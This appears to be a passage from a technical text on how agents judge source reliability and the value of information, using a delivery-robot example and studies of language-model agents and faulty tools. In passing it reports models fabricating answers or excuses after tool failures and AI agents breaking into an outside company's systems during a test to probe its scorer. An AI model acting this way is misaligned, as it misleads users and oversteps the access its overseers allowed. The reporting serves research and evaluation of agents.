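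Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether language models can recognize copied information. They gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed on one fact about a fictional person, place or thing. Most of the models favored government sources and newspapers over individuals and social media users. The researchers then set one government table against two identical tables from social media. The models' answers shifted towards the social media tables by an average of 34 percentage points when the tables came from different users, and by 30 points when both came from the same user. Naming two users above a single table shifted the answers by only 6 points. The models were therefore responding mostly to the repeated text and very little to the number of people behind it.

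### Learning how reliable a source is

If the robot doesn't know how reliable its camera is, it can compare the camera's reports with what it finds at the bridge. Suppose it has checked 20 reports, and the camera was right on 15 of 16 open days and 3 of 4 closed days. Starting from a uniform prior for each state, the robot estimates the camera's accuracy at 16/18, or 0.889, on open days and 4/6, or 0.667, on closed days. A "closed" report then has a likelihood ratio of 1/6 for open against closed, and leaves the robot with a belief of 0.4 that the bridge is open, rather than 0.308. The estimate for closed days is less certain because the robot has checked only four.

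The robot's own choices also bias the checks. If it takes another route whenever the camera reports "closed", it learns how often the bridge is closed after an "open" report but never finds out which "closed" reports were false. It could therefore keep using a camera that constantly raises false alarms. Occasionally going to the bridge after a "closed" report would let it estimate how often those reports are false.

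Uncertainty about a source's reliability also makes its reports depend on each other. Suppose the camera is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or to be no better than a coin toss. One "closed" report multiplies the odds of closure by 2.33. A second multiplies them by only 1.75, because both reports are worthless if the camera is no better than a coin toss.

An agent can learn something about a sensor's accuracy even if no report is ever checked. A robot that trusts its traffic records can look at how often the camera shows "open". It should expect 74% from a camera that is right 90% of the time and 56% from one that is right 60% of the time. Seeing 74% wouldn't prove that the camera is accurate, since a random device could also show "open" on 74% of days.

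Three or more independent sources allow a better estimate. Suppose each camera is equally accurate in both states and better than chance, and let *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> be the accuracies of two of them. If they agree on a fraction *g* of days, then

2*g* − 1 = (2*a*<sub>1</sub> − 1)(2*a*<sub>2</sub> − 1).

Three cameras give three such equations, one for each pair. If the pairs agree on 74%, 58% and 56% of days, the only solution is accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The robot can therefore identify the best camera without visiting the bridge. Two cameras would give only one equation for two unknowns.

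This method fails when some sources are copies of others. Suppose that two of the cameras share one feed that is right 60% of the time, and the third is right 90% of the time. The two copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the good camera on 58% of days. The equations then give the copies an accuracy of 1 and the good camera 0.58. The Dawid–Skene method of 1979, which estimates sources' error rates from their patterns of agreement, also assumes that sources err independently. Kohli found that Dawid–Skene and votes weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between his panel and an independent one. *CrEst* (2025) uses agreement to score documents before a language model reads them, assuming that credible documents tend to resemble the others in the set. That works against stray errors, but several copies of one false story would also resemble each other.

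An agent that can't write down a sensor model may still be able to learn which source of information helps. Eck and Soh (2015), in *To Ask, Sense, or Share*, studied robots that meet without prior arrangement, for instance after a disaster, and must choose between using their own noisy sensors and asking their neighbors. Each robot learned from experience how much each action improved its knowledge, and this worked better than relying as much as possible on either source. But the robots were rewarded for being fairly certain, and a robot can become more certain without becoming more accurate. For example, if it passes on a guess and later hears it back from a neighbor, it may count its own guess as confirmation.

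### Sources that drift, fail or deceive

A long record can hide a recent change. Suppose the camera was right in 90 of 100 checks before mud splashed the lens and has been right in 10 of 20 since. The whole record gives an estimated accuracy of 0.83, while the last 20 checks give 0.5. Relying only on recent checks lets the robot adapt quickly but discards useful evidence when nothing has changed.

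If a source fails openly, for example by returning an error message, the agent knows it has no report. An undetected failure is more dangerous because the agent updates on a worthless report as if it were good.

Deception differs from noise because the errors serve someone's purpose. A rival courier who gains whenever the robot goes round might report "closed" in both states, so the report would carry no information. Another rival could send 50 true reports, raising the robot's estimate of the rival's accuracy to 51/52, and then lie about the one delivery that matters. Past accuracy is good evidence of future accuracy only if the source's incentives stay the same.

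### Treating advice as an observation

People often say what to do without describing what they have seen. *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2022) treats such advice as evidence about the state of the world. In its example, a pilot flying low knows of another aircraft to the left, yet an air traffic controller recommends a left turn. The pilot should ask what would make that good advice, and might conclude that there is high ground ahead.

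The agent needs the probability of each suggestion in each state. Asmar and Kochenderfer estimate these probabilities from the agent's own policy. In their "scaled rational" model, with probability τ the adviser recommends what the agent would do if it could see the state, and otherwise it recommends one of the other actions. If a dispatcher tells the delivery robot to go round and τ is 0.9, the belief falls to 0.308, as it would after a "closed" report from the better camera.

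Their "noisy rational" model makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. The probability of suggesting action *a* in state *s* is proportional to

exp(λ *Q*(*s*, *a*)),

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking *a* in that state and acting well afterwards. The number λ measures the adviser's quality, from 0 for random suggestions upwards. With λ at 0.02 on the robot's scale of utilities, "go round" lowers the belief only to about 0.50, because sending the robot round an open bridge is a fairly cheap mistake, with a loss of 60. "Take the bridge" raises it to 0.98, because sending it to a closed bridge would lose 140.

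Asmar and Kochenderfer tested both models on two standard problems. In Tag, an agent chases a hidden target around a grid. It loses 1 point per move, gains 10 for catching the target and loses 10 for a failed attempt. In RockSample, a robot gains 10 points for each good rock it collects and for leaving the area, and loses 10 for each bad rock. Its sensor works less well at a distance. An adviser who could see everything raised the average score in Tag from −10.7 to −1.6 for an agent that always obeyed, and to −1.8 for agents that treated the advice as evidence and trusted it highly.

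Agents that used advice as evidence needed less of it. In one version of RockSample, the obedient agent received 8.4 suggestions per run that differed from its own plan and scored 16.9. An agent using the scaled rational model scored 16.4 with only 2.8 such suggestions, because each one corrected its belief and improved its later choices too. These agents also did better than unassisted ones when more than half the suggestions were random. Both models assume that the adviser wants the agent to succeed, and Asmar and Kochenderfer acknowledge that the models would fail with a malicious adviser.

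In that work, the designer had to choose τ or λ in advance. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) instead makes the adviser's quality part of the hidden state. The agent holds a joint belief about the world and λ, which can be 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10, and updates it after each suggestion. Suppose the delivery robot thinks its dispatcher is equally likely to be reliable (right 90% of the time) or guessing. If the dispatcher says "go round" and the robot then sees clearly that the bridge is open, its probability that the dispatcher is reliable falls from 0.5 to 0.17.

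The table gives average scores in a version of RockSample with eight rocks, where a robot that knew the quality of every rock would score 28.5.

| Agent | Poor adviser (λ = 1) | Fair adviser (λ = 2) | Good adviser (λ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores advice | 21.6 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Always obeys | 12.4 | 21.1 | 27.6 |
| Assumes λ = 5 | 15.0 | 23.3 | 27.9 |
| Assumes λ = 1 | 23.6 | 25.6 | 26.9 |
| Learns λ | 23.6 | 26.3 | 27.8 |

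An agent that trusted a poor adviser too much did worse than one that ignored all advice, but an agent that gave the same adviser's suggestions the right weight benefited from them. The learning agent came within 0.1 points of the best result in every column.

The agent can allow for drift by assuming that λ has a small chance of changing at each step. When its adviser got worse, an agent that assumed a 5% chance recovered faster than one that assumed no change. But it also lost most of what it had learned about the adviser within about 33 steps, roughly the length of one game of Tag.

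In another set of tests, advice came only when the agent asked for it. In Tag, asking used up a turn, during which the target could move. When the adviser was random, an agent that assumed λ = 5 asked 21.6 times per game and scored −15.0, compared with −10.8 for an agent without advice. The learning agent that assumed no drift asked 0.3 times and scored −11.3. But an agent can learn how good its adviser is only by asking. In RockSample, where each question lowered the score by 1 point, the learning agents never asked, even when the adviser was excellent. An agent that assumed a fixed adviser quality scored 1.6 points more than one without advice. All the advisers in these tests were simulated, so the results don't show how well the models fit human advice.

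### Language-model agents and faulty tools

Recent tests of language-model agents show that they notice error messages much more reliably than wrong content. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, with one fault inserted into most of the 1,920 trials. When a tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem 91.3% of the time. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%, they did so 58.8% of the time. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked properly, so a reported problem is weak evidence of a wrong value, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. Models that reasoned at length before acting noticed faults less often than their ordinary counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points.

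*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, 2026) found a similar split in what models tell users when a tool fails to supply a usable value. When the tool's status was "error", no answer was dishonest. When the status was "ok" but the value was, for instance, empty, cut off or out of date, up to 45.3% of answers asserted something the tool had not supplied or made up an excuse. Requiring the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded cut the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. Kraishan's similar remedy, an instruction to check each result, had no effect. One likely reason is that many of Sethi's faults were visible in the output, while Kraishan's wrong values looked normal.

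*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 14 models passed on false information from three kinds of tool. In the table below, an override means that a model adopted the false content on an item it answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool | False content adopted | Correct answers overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another language model summarizing documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
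| Program that runs code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Some of this reliance is reasonable, because search results are often more current than a model's memory and a computer seldom gets a multiplication wrong. An agent may do well on average by trusting them over itself. But that doesn't justify all of the reliance, since the models adopted an unrelated replacement in 12.6% of the search runs that contained one, even where it was the wrong kind of answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor. Trust also depended on how the information arrived. Six models adopted 40.2% of false calculation results from the tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs. On a subset of the search questions, the newer models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted about half of the plausible false answers.

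### How misplaced trust shows

A designer can test for misplaced trust by changing a source's reliability and seeing whether the agent responds. Yang and colleagues attached reliability scores to false search results and told six models to take the scores into account. The models adopted 73.7% of results with a score of 0.95 and 71.5% of those with a score of 0.10. An agent that treated the scores as reliabilities should have shown a much larger difference between the two. A designer can also repeat a report word for word from the same source, which should leave the agent's belief unchanged.

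An agent's reasoning may contain doubts that its answer omits, so a designer who reads only the answers would miss them. When two Qwen models adopted a false calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in at least 87.9% of runs and gave the correct value in at least 64.2%. Across all the models, only 4.2% of the answers that passed on false search or calculation results included a warning to the user.

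Tests should also include true reports, because an agent could pass a test containing only false ones by rejecting everything. When Yang and colleagues told six models to compare search results with their own knowledge, the models adopted false results less often (67.6%, down from 75.4%), but their accuracy with true results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling them to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption of false results only to 70.0%, but did not lower accuracy.

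A check helps only if it can fail independently of the original report. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), which tests data-analysis agents, warns against assuming that a check returns correct evidence. If a data dictionary gives an outdated meaning for a column, a second query that relies on it will repeat the error. The delivery robot has the same problem if it takes a second photograph through a dirty lens, but a dispatcher watching the bridge through another camera could give it new evidence.

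## Deciding whether to gather information or act

Each look at the bridge takes the robot time, so before using a camera it must decide whether the report is worth the delay. A doctor faces the same decision before ordering a test, as does a software agent before asking its user a question. The standard method is to work out how much better the agent expects its choice to be with the information than without it.

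### What an observation is worth

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed this calculation in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard's paper *Information Value Theory* followed in 1966. Let *V*(*b*) be the expected utility of the best action under belief *b*, and let *b*<sub>*y*</sub> be the agent's belief after it receives answer *y*. The value of information of a question *q* is then

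VOI(*q*) = Σ P(*y*) *V*(*b*<sub>*y*</sub>) − *V*(*b*), summed over all possible answers *y*.

The sum is what the agent expects to earn if it waits for the answer, and the last term is what it expects to earn if it acts now. The agent can calculate both before it learns the answer.

With no further information, the delivery robot takes the bridge, for an expected utility of 60. If it could find out for certain whether the bridge was open, it would cross on the 80% of trips when the bridge was open and go round on the rest, for an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88. Perfect information is therefore worth 28. The whole gain comes from trips when the bridge is closed, on which the robot gets 40 instead of −100. No camera can be worth more than 28 for this decision.

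The table below gives the calculation for the camera that is right 90% of the time. Each entry is the probability of a report multiplied by the expected utility of a route after that report. For example, the probability that the bridge is open and the camera shows "open" is 0.72, and the probability that the bridge is closed and the camera shows "open" is 0.02, so the first entry is 72 − 2 = 70.

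| | Camera shows "open" | Camera shows "closed" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 70 | −10 | 60 |
| Long route | 29.6 | 10.4 | 40 |

Without the camera, the robot must choose one row, and the better row gives 60. With the camera, it can choose the better entry in each column, for a total of 70 + 10.4 = 80.4. The camera is therefore worth 80.4 − 60 = 20.4.

The camera that is right 60% of the time has no value to the robot, because the robot takes the bridge whatever the camera shows. An observation has value only if at least one possible result would change the decision, not just the belief. If a camera is right with probability *a* in both states, its value is 76*a* − 48 wherever that is positive, so it has to be right more than about 63% of the time to have any value.

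The value of perfect information also depends on the robot's prior belief that the bridge is open. It would be 7 if that belief were 0.95, and 30 if it were 0.5. The maximum is 42, at a belief of 0.7. The robot is less uncertain about the bridge at 0.7 than at 0.5, but at 0.7 the two routes have equal expected utility.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that a free observation never lowers expected utility. The table above already contains the argument. Let *g*(*a*, *y*) be the entry for action *a* and result *y*. Then

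value of deciding now = max over *a* of Σ *g*(*a*, *y*), summed over all results *y*,

value of deciding afterwards = Σ [ max over *a* of *g*(*a*, *y*) ], summed over all results *y*.

An agent that chooses separately in each column can always pick the entry from the row with the highest total, so it can't do worse than that row, and it does better in any column where another row has a higher entry. Its total equals that row's total only if a single action is best, or tied for best, after every possible result. This is the same fact as the convexity of the value function in a POMDP.

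Good had predecessors. Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in two manuscript pages from the 1920s, which Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge*. Janina Hosiasson published a forerunner of the theorem in 1931, a neglected work that Torsell (2024) draws attention to in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

The theorem concerns expected value, so a particular look can still do harm. On 8% of trips, the 90% camera shows "closed" when the bridge is open, and the robot earns 60 less than if it had not looked. It should still look, because the gains on other trips outweigh these losses. The expectation also depends on the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. A robot that believes its 60% camera is right 90% of the time expects to gain 20.4 per trip by looking, but it loses 2.4 on average because it goes round after "closed" reports it should have ignored.

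### When free information can do harm

The proof relies on several assumptions, and each of them can fail.

Good's theorem assumes that looking does not itself lower utility. If looking lowers the robot's utility by 25, the 90% camera is not worth using and a perfect one gives a net gain of only 3. Sometimes the information itself makes an option worse. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adapts an example from Bradley and Steele in which a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. A free plot summary would reveal the villain and spoil the novel, so the reader would end up with the biography.

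Gathering information must also leave the world and the available actions unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to make sure. Similarly, a robot that tests a weak ramp by driving onto it may destroy the route it was checking. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that acquiring information can also make people worse off because of how others respond.

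The agent must expect to update its belief by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who is about to receive a brain parasite that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. Suppose a software fault similarly reverses the robot's camera reports. Even with a perfect camera, the robot would go round when the bridge was open and drive to the bridge when it was closed, for an expected utility of 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × (−100) = 12. A robot that knows about the fault and can't correct for it should leave the camera off, for an expected utility of 60.

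The value of information is ambiguous for an agent that doesn't use Bayes' rule. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) distinguishes judging the agent's later choice by the correct belief from judging it by the distorted belief the agent will hold when it chooses. The paper shows that information can have positive value for such an agent from its own perspective only. If a designer asks the agent whether its observations are useful, it may therefore sincerely but wrongly say yes.

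Finally, the agent must choose by expected utility. A robot that instead chooses the route with the best worst case can do worse with a free camera than without one. Suppose it trusts its 0.8 probability that the bridge is open but knows only that the camera is right somewhere between 50% and 100% of the time. After an "open" report, crossing still earns at least 60 on average, so the robot crosses. After a "closed" report, the camera might be perfect and the bridge certainly closed, so the robot goes round for 40. If the camera is no better than a coin toss, this policy earns 50 on average, compared with the 60 the robot could count on without the camera.

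The harm disappears if the robot can commit in advance to ignoring the camera. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves the general result that, under a worst-case rule, the value of information can't be negative if policies that ignore the signal remain available, but it can be if the agent has to act on the signal. The commitment is difficult for the robot to keep because once it has seen "closed", its own rule requires it to go round.

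The theorem also fails under evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what the action would be evidence for. In Newcomb's problem, the standard case, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to also take a transparent box containing $1,000. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box. Skyrms asks whether it would accept a free look inside first, given that the predictor is just as accurate about people who receive the offer. The agent would refuse, because it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

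Schwarz argues that causal decision theory, which judges actions by their effects, has counterexamples too. In one of them, a predictor has put $1 in a black box if she expected the agent to look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she did not. An agent that thinks both equally likely would take the white box, for an expected $1. Because the decision to look is evidence about what the predictor expected, looking would convince the agent that the money was in the black box. It would then take that box, which is worth an expected 50 cents at the original even odds. An engineer can usually ignore these cases, since nobody fills or closes the bridge according to a forecast of the robot's behavior, but they matter for an agent whose opponents try to predict what it will do.

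### Four rules for when to ask

When information has a cost, the natural rule is to subtract the cost of asking a question from its value of information, VOI(*q*). The agent asks the question with the highest net value if that value is above zero, and acts otherwise. Many systems use a simpler rule.

The simplest rule is a confidence threshold, under which the agent keeps gathering information until it is, say, 90% sure of the best action. This rule needs no utilities, but it treats trivial and serious decisions alike. Suppose all the robot's utilities were a hundred times smaller, making its three outcomes worth 1, −1 and 0.4. It would be exactly as unsure about the bridge, but perfect information would be worth 0.28 instead of 28. If looking reduced utility by 1 in both cases, the robot should look only in the original one, but any confidence threshold would give the same answer in both.

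Another approach is to choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits. This makes sense when the agent doesn't yet know how it will use the information. When it does know, the number of bits can be a poor guide to which observation would be most useful, even among observations of the same bridge.

| Camera | Information gain (bits) | Value of information |
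|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.72 | 28 |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.36 | 20.4 |
| Catches every closure, but shows "closed" on half of open days | 0.17 | 4 |
| Catches a quarter of closures, and never shows "closed" on an open day | 0.12 | 7 |
| Right 60% of the time | 0.02 | 0 |

The camera that misses most closures provides less information than the one that catches them all, but it is worth more because the robot avoids a loss of 140 whenever it shows "closed". The other camera's false alarms often send the robot round an open bridge. The 60% camera has a positive information gain, so an agent that considered only information gain would use it whenever it was free, and perhaps even when it was not.

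A third rule, KnowNo, offers a statistical guarantee. Ren and colleagues introduced it for robots in *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023). A language model lists possible next actions and gives each a probability. To set a cut-off, the designer first runs the model on past cases in which the right action is known. With 99 such cases and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest probability the model gave to a right action. In a new case, the robot keeps every action whose probability reaches the cut-off. If only one action remains, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. As long as new cases resemble the past ones, the actions it keeps will include the right one at least 90% of the time on average.

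This method, called conformal prediction, has the advantage that its guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. Poor probabilities make the robot ask more often. A calculation of the value of information has no such guarantee. But conformal prediction's guarantee counts every mistake equally and ignores the burden of asking. For example, the bridge is the right route on 80% of days, so a robot that always crosses without looking meets an 80% target but misses an observation that could be worth 28.

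### Estimating the value of a question with a language model

To use the net-value rule, an agent needs a belief, a set of utilities and a prediction of how each answer would change its belief. These are easy to write down for a bridge and a camera, but not for a user who asks an assistant to book a flight to London. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model supply the missing probabilities:

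1. The model gives a probability to each thing the user might want, or to each disease the patient might have.
2. The agent calculates the expected utility of the best action it could take now.
3. The model writes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
4. For each question, the model predicts the answer under each possibility. Weighting these predictions by the belief gives the probability of each answer.
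5. For each answer, the model estimates its belief again as though the user had just given that answer, and the agent finds the best action under the new belief. The average over the answers, minus the result of step 2, is the value of the question.
6. The agent subtracts a fixed cost per question. If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

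Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a game of 20 Questions, the agent earned 1 point for identifying which of 100 animals was the answer, or 10 points for identifying which of 15 diseases a patient had. In the other tasks, it predicted which of three flights a user would choose, or bought a product after the researchers removed details from the request.

Two dialogues show how the agent responds to the stakes. In the first, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, it correctly guessed "alpaca" after eight questions at only 55% confidence, because another question was no longer worth the penalty. Waiting for 90% confidence would have taken 17 questions and led to the same answer. In the second, a medical case, an agent using a confidence threshold stopped after nine questions and gave a wrong diagnosis, while the agent that calculated the value of asking more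 continued to the thirteenth question and got it right. Dong and colleagues chose these dialogues to illustrate the method, so they don't show how often it does better than a threshold.

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best baseline in 18 of 20 conditions, by up to 1.36 points. They don't list the 20 conditions. The score for 20 Questions adds up ten animal games and one diagnosis, for a maximum of 20, so a gain of 1.36 is about 7% of the maximum. That gain comes from the following comparison, which used Gemini and varied the penalty for asking a question.

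| Cost per question | Best baseline | Value-of-information agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

The comparison favors the baselines in one respect, since Dong and colleagues tried several settings for each and kept the best, while their own method needed no tuning, although a designer must set the utilities and the cost of a question. But small differences mean little, because a second set of results for the same model and game gives the agent 7.38 instead of 8.64 at a cost of 0.01. A baseline was slightly ahead in three of the 12 comparisons, which covered three sets of tasks, two models and two costs. One was the 20 Questions game with GPT-4.1 at a cost of 0.01, where asking as many questions as the rules allowed scored 14.40 against the agent's 14.14.

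An agent with accurate estimates never expects to lose by following the net-value rule, since it can always act at once. The agent in the bottom row of the table ended up below zero, so it must have overestimated what its questions would achieve. Dong and colleagues found that the models' confidence was reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diagnoses, which account for half of the maximum score. The optimizer's curse probably also contributed, because the agent picks the question with the highest of several noisy estimates. Both errors matter most when each question carries a large penalty.

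### When the user can correct a mistake

In many conversations, an agent that acts wrongly can try again after the user says what was wrong. Suppose the delivery robot could also recover, by turning round at a closed bridge and arriving late, for a utility of 10 instead of −100. The short route would then be worth 82, and perfect information would be worth only 6. Driving to the bridge would be a way to check whether it was open, at a fairly small expected loss.

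*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this possibility into an agent called REVOIR, which is also meant to handle requests whose possible meanings can't be listed in advance. A language model proposes several hypotheses, in words, about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. REVOIR scales these scores to add up to 1 and uses them as its belief.

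To value acting now, the agent drafts an action, and the model rates it under each hypothesis. The immediate value is the weighted average of these ratings, minus any cost. If the user can correct the agent, the agent also simulates the correction that a user with each intention would make, revises its belief, and adds the value of a second attempt minus the cost of the correction. To value asking, the agent drafts several questions and simulates an answer to each under every hypothesis. It then estimates the value of acting after the answer and subtracts the user's effort in reading and replying. It asks only if the best question has a higher value than acting now.

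One of the two tests used ambiguous factual questions, with another language model playing the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with an otherwise identical version that pursued information gain. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and no corrections allowed, REVOIR reached its best correctness score, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. The information-gain version asked up to nine questions and stayed just under 0.54. When the user could make corrections, REVOIR needed 3.6 questions and corrections in total to score 0.57, while the information-gain version needed 6.9 to score 0.58. REVOIR was the only method tested that needed less input from the user once corrections were possible.

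The reduction in questions is clearer than any gain in correctness. An ordinary prompted agent, which reasoned in words about what to do next, scored 0.54 with 3.8 questions when no corrections were allowed. An agent that sampled 20 such responses at each step and followed the majority used far more computation and scored 0.56, slightly above REVOIR. Even an agent that had seen the correct answer and restated it in its own words scored only 0.62, so there was little room for any method to score much higher than the others.

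The differences were larger in the other test, ADAPT, where an agent does kitchen tasks for a simulated user with unstated preferences, such as preferring non-dairy milk. The score is the share of the user's preferences that the final result satisfies.

| Method | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|
| REVOIR with examples of other users, familiar users | 58.8% |
| REVOIR with examples of other users, new users | 56.0% |
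| REVOIR without examples, familiar users | 51.5% |
| REVOIR without examples, new users | 49.5% |
| Model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions | 44% |

"Familiar" users are those whose preferences appeared in the prompt for REVOIR with examples. This version asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model and scored about six points higher than an agent that asked at every opportunity, which suggests that a good model of what users tend to want can help more than asking many questions. The 44% figure comes from the earlier study that created the benchmark, not from a new run. REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, while the other agents could ask along the way.

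Greater reasoning effort was no substitute for the calculation. GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked for clarification on the ambiguous questions when its reasoning effort was set above "low". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that such models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they have understood the question.

Both studies used simulated users, who always reply and never lose patience. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their simulated user with human annotators, who agreed with it on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. This is some evidence that single replies are simulated well, but little evidence of how a real person would react to a fifth question.

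### Looking one step ahead

REVOIR and the agent of Dong and colleagues both value a question as if the agent will act immediately after the answer. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* uses the same shortcut in its version of Battleship. A player called the Captain tries to sink hidden ships on a board of 64 squares, and can take up to 40 shots and ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a partner who can see the board. The Captain's program finds the question with the highest information gain and estimates how likely its best shot would be to hit after the answer. It multiplies this probability by 0.95, a small penalty for delay, and asks the question if the result is higher than the chance of a hit now. For example, if its best shot has a 30% chance of hitting now and would have a 40% chance on average after the answer, the program asks, because 95% of 40% is 38%, which is more than 30%.

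The study separates the benefit of asking better questions from the benefit of using the answers well. Its targeting score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.367 on its own and GPT-4o scored 0.450. When the program chose more informative questions for them, these scores rose by less than 0.03, because the models still aimed badly. When the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, the scores rose to 0.764 and 0.782, and both models beat the human players in over 80% of matched games. So information gain ranked questions well here, but the answers helped little until the program also used them to choose shots.

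The one-step rule also affected when the models asked questions. Without it, the weaker models tended to use nearly all their questions at the start. The 42 human players and GPT-5 asked about eight per game and kept some for later, and the rule moved the weaker models towards this pattern.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can still miss observations that are useful only in combination. For example, one report from the 60% camera never changes the robot's route, so a one-step calculation puts the camera's value at zero, and the robot won't use it if looking lowers its utility at all. But two independent "closed" reports would lower the robot's belief to 0.64, below the break-even point, and it would go round. With the option of a second look, the camera is worth 2.4 before subtracting the utility lost by looking. If each look lowers utility by 0.5 and the robot takes the second only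 when the first shows "closed", the expected loss from looking is 0.72, which leaves an expected net gain of 1.68. A robot that follows the one-step rule misses this gain because it rejects the first look.

The same thing happens when a doctor's first question only establishes which test to order, or when a user's answer makes sense only together with another. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is short-sighted in this way. A planner that looks further ahead avoids the problem, but the number of possible dialogues multiplies with every extra question. A remedy that needs less computation is to estimate the value of a few fixed sets of questions as well as single questions.

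The shortcut can also make an agent ask too soon. The Battleship rule has no term for using up one of the 15 questions, even though the Captain may have more use for it later. Similarly, taking a photograph from the depot might be better for the delivery robot than leaving at once, but still be a poor choice if the robot will pass a much better view of the bridge in five minutes. The agent should compare asking a question with the best plan that leaves that question out, which may include a better question later.

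### Costs that nobody wrote down

The net-value rule weighs the value of an observation only against the downsides included in the agent's utility function. If the robot could get a clearer view of the bridge by stopping in a cycle lane or filming through someone's window, it would do so whenever the view was worth more than the time it took, unless its designers had assigned a penalty to the obstruction or the intrusion. A prohibition would work as well as a penalty, but the designers would have to anticipate the need for either. In August 2026 METR reported that AI agents that had broken into an outside company's systems during a test seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

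Designers also have to guess how much of a burden it is for a person to be interrupted. Dong and colleagues penalize every question by the same amount, while Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users set the number of words they are willing to read or write, and penalize only messages that exceed it. Neither measured how much real users mind being asked. If the true burden of each interruption on a dispatcher were 30, the delivery robot should never ask about the bridge, since even a perfect answer is worth only 28. If it were 5, the robot should ask a dispatcher who is right 90% of the time, for an expected net gain of 15.4.

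## Asking people to reduce the agent's uncertainty

A dispatcher who answers questions about the bridge is another source of information, and the robot can value an answer the same way it values a camera report. People can also correct the robot's world model, judge whether it can manage a climb, or tell it which part of its plan will fail. But they have other work to do, make mistakes and sometimes don't reply.

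The argument for asking a person has four premises: the person knows something the agent doesn't, the person makes mistakes on different occasions from the agent, at least one possible answer would change the agent's plan, and the agent expects to gain more from the answer than it loses by asking. The first three give the answer some value, and the fourth determines whether that value is enough to justify asking.

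### When the dispatcher is worth asking

Suppose the dispatcher is right 95% of the time, whether the bridge is open or closed. The robot's camera is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the dispatcher's. Asking the dispatcher a question lowers the robot's utility by 10. The robot has already seen a camera report, which did not lower its utility.

| | Camera shows "open" | Camera shows "closed" |
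|---|---|---|
| Belief that the bridge is open | 0.973 | 0.308 |
| Best choice without asking | Short route, worth 94.6 | Long route, worth 40 |
| Belief if the dispatcher says "open" | 0.999 | 0.894 |
| Belief if the dispatcher says "closed" | 0.655 | 0.023 |
| Value of the answer | 0.7 | 12.7 |
| Value minus cost | −9.3 | 2.7 |

After the camera shows "open", the robot should not ask the dispatcher. The dispatcher would say "closed" only 7% of the time, and even then the robot would only slightly prefer the long route. Even a dispatcher who was never wrong would raise the robot's expected utility by only 3.8. After the camera shows "closed", the robot should ask. There is a 33% chance that the dispatcher will say "open", and the robot can then cross for an expected utility of 78.8 instead of taking the long route for 40.

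The result depends on how accurate the dispatcher is and how independent of the camera. If the dispatcher only watches the same camera image and reads it as the robot does, the answer is worth nothing, though it would be worth something if the dispatcher could spot a barrier that the robot's software overlooks. If the dispatcher looks at the bridge independently half the time and otherwise repeats the camera's report, the answer after a "closed" report is worth 6.3, which is too little to justify asking. An independent dispatcher who is right only 90% of the time gives an answer worth 6.9, which is also too little.

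### Descriptions and sketches as observations

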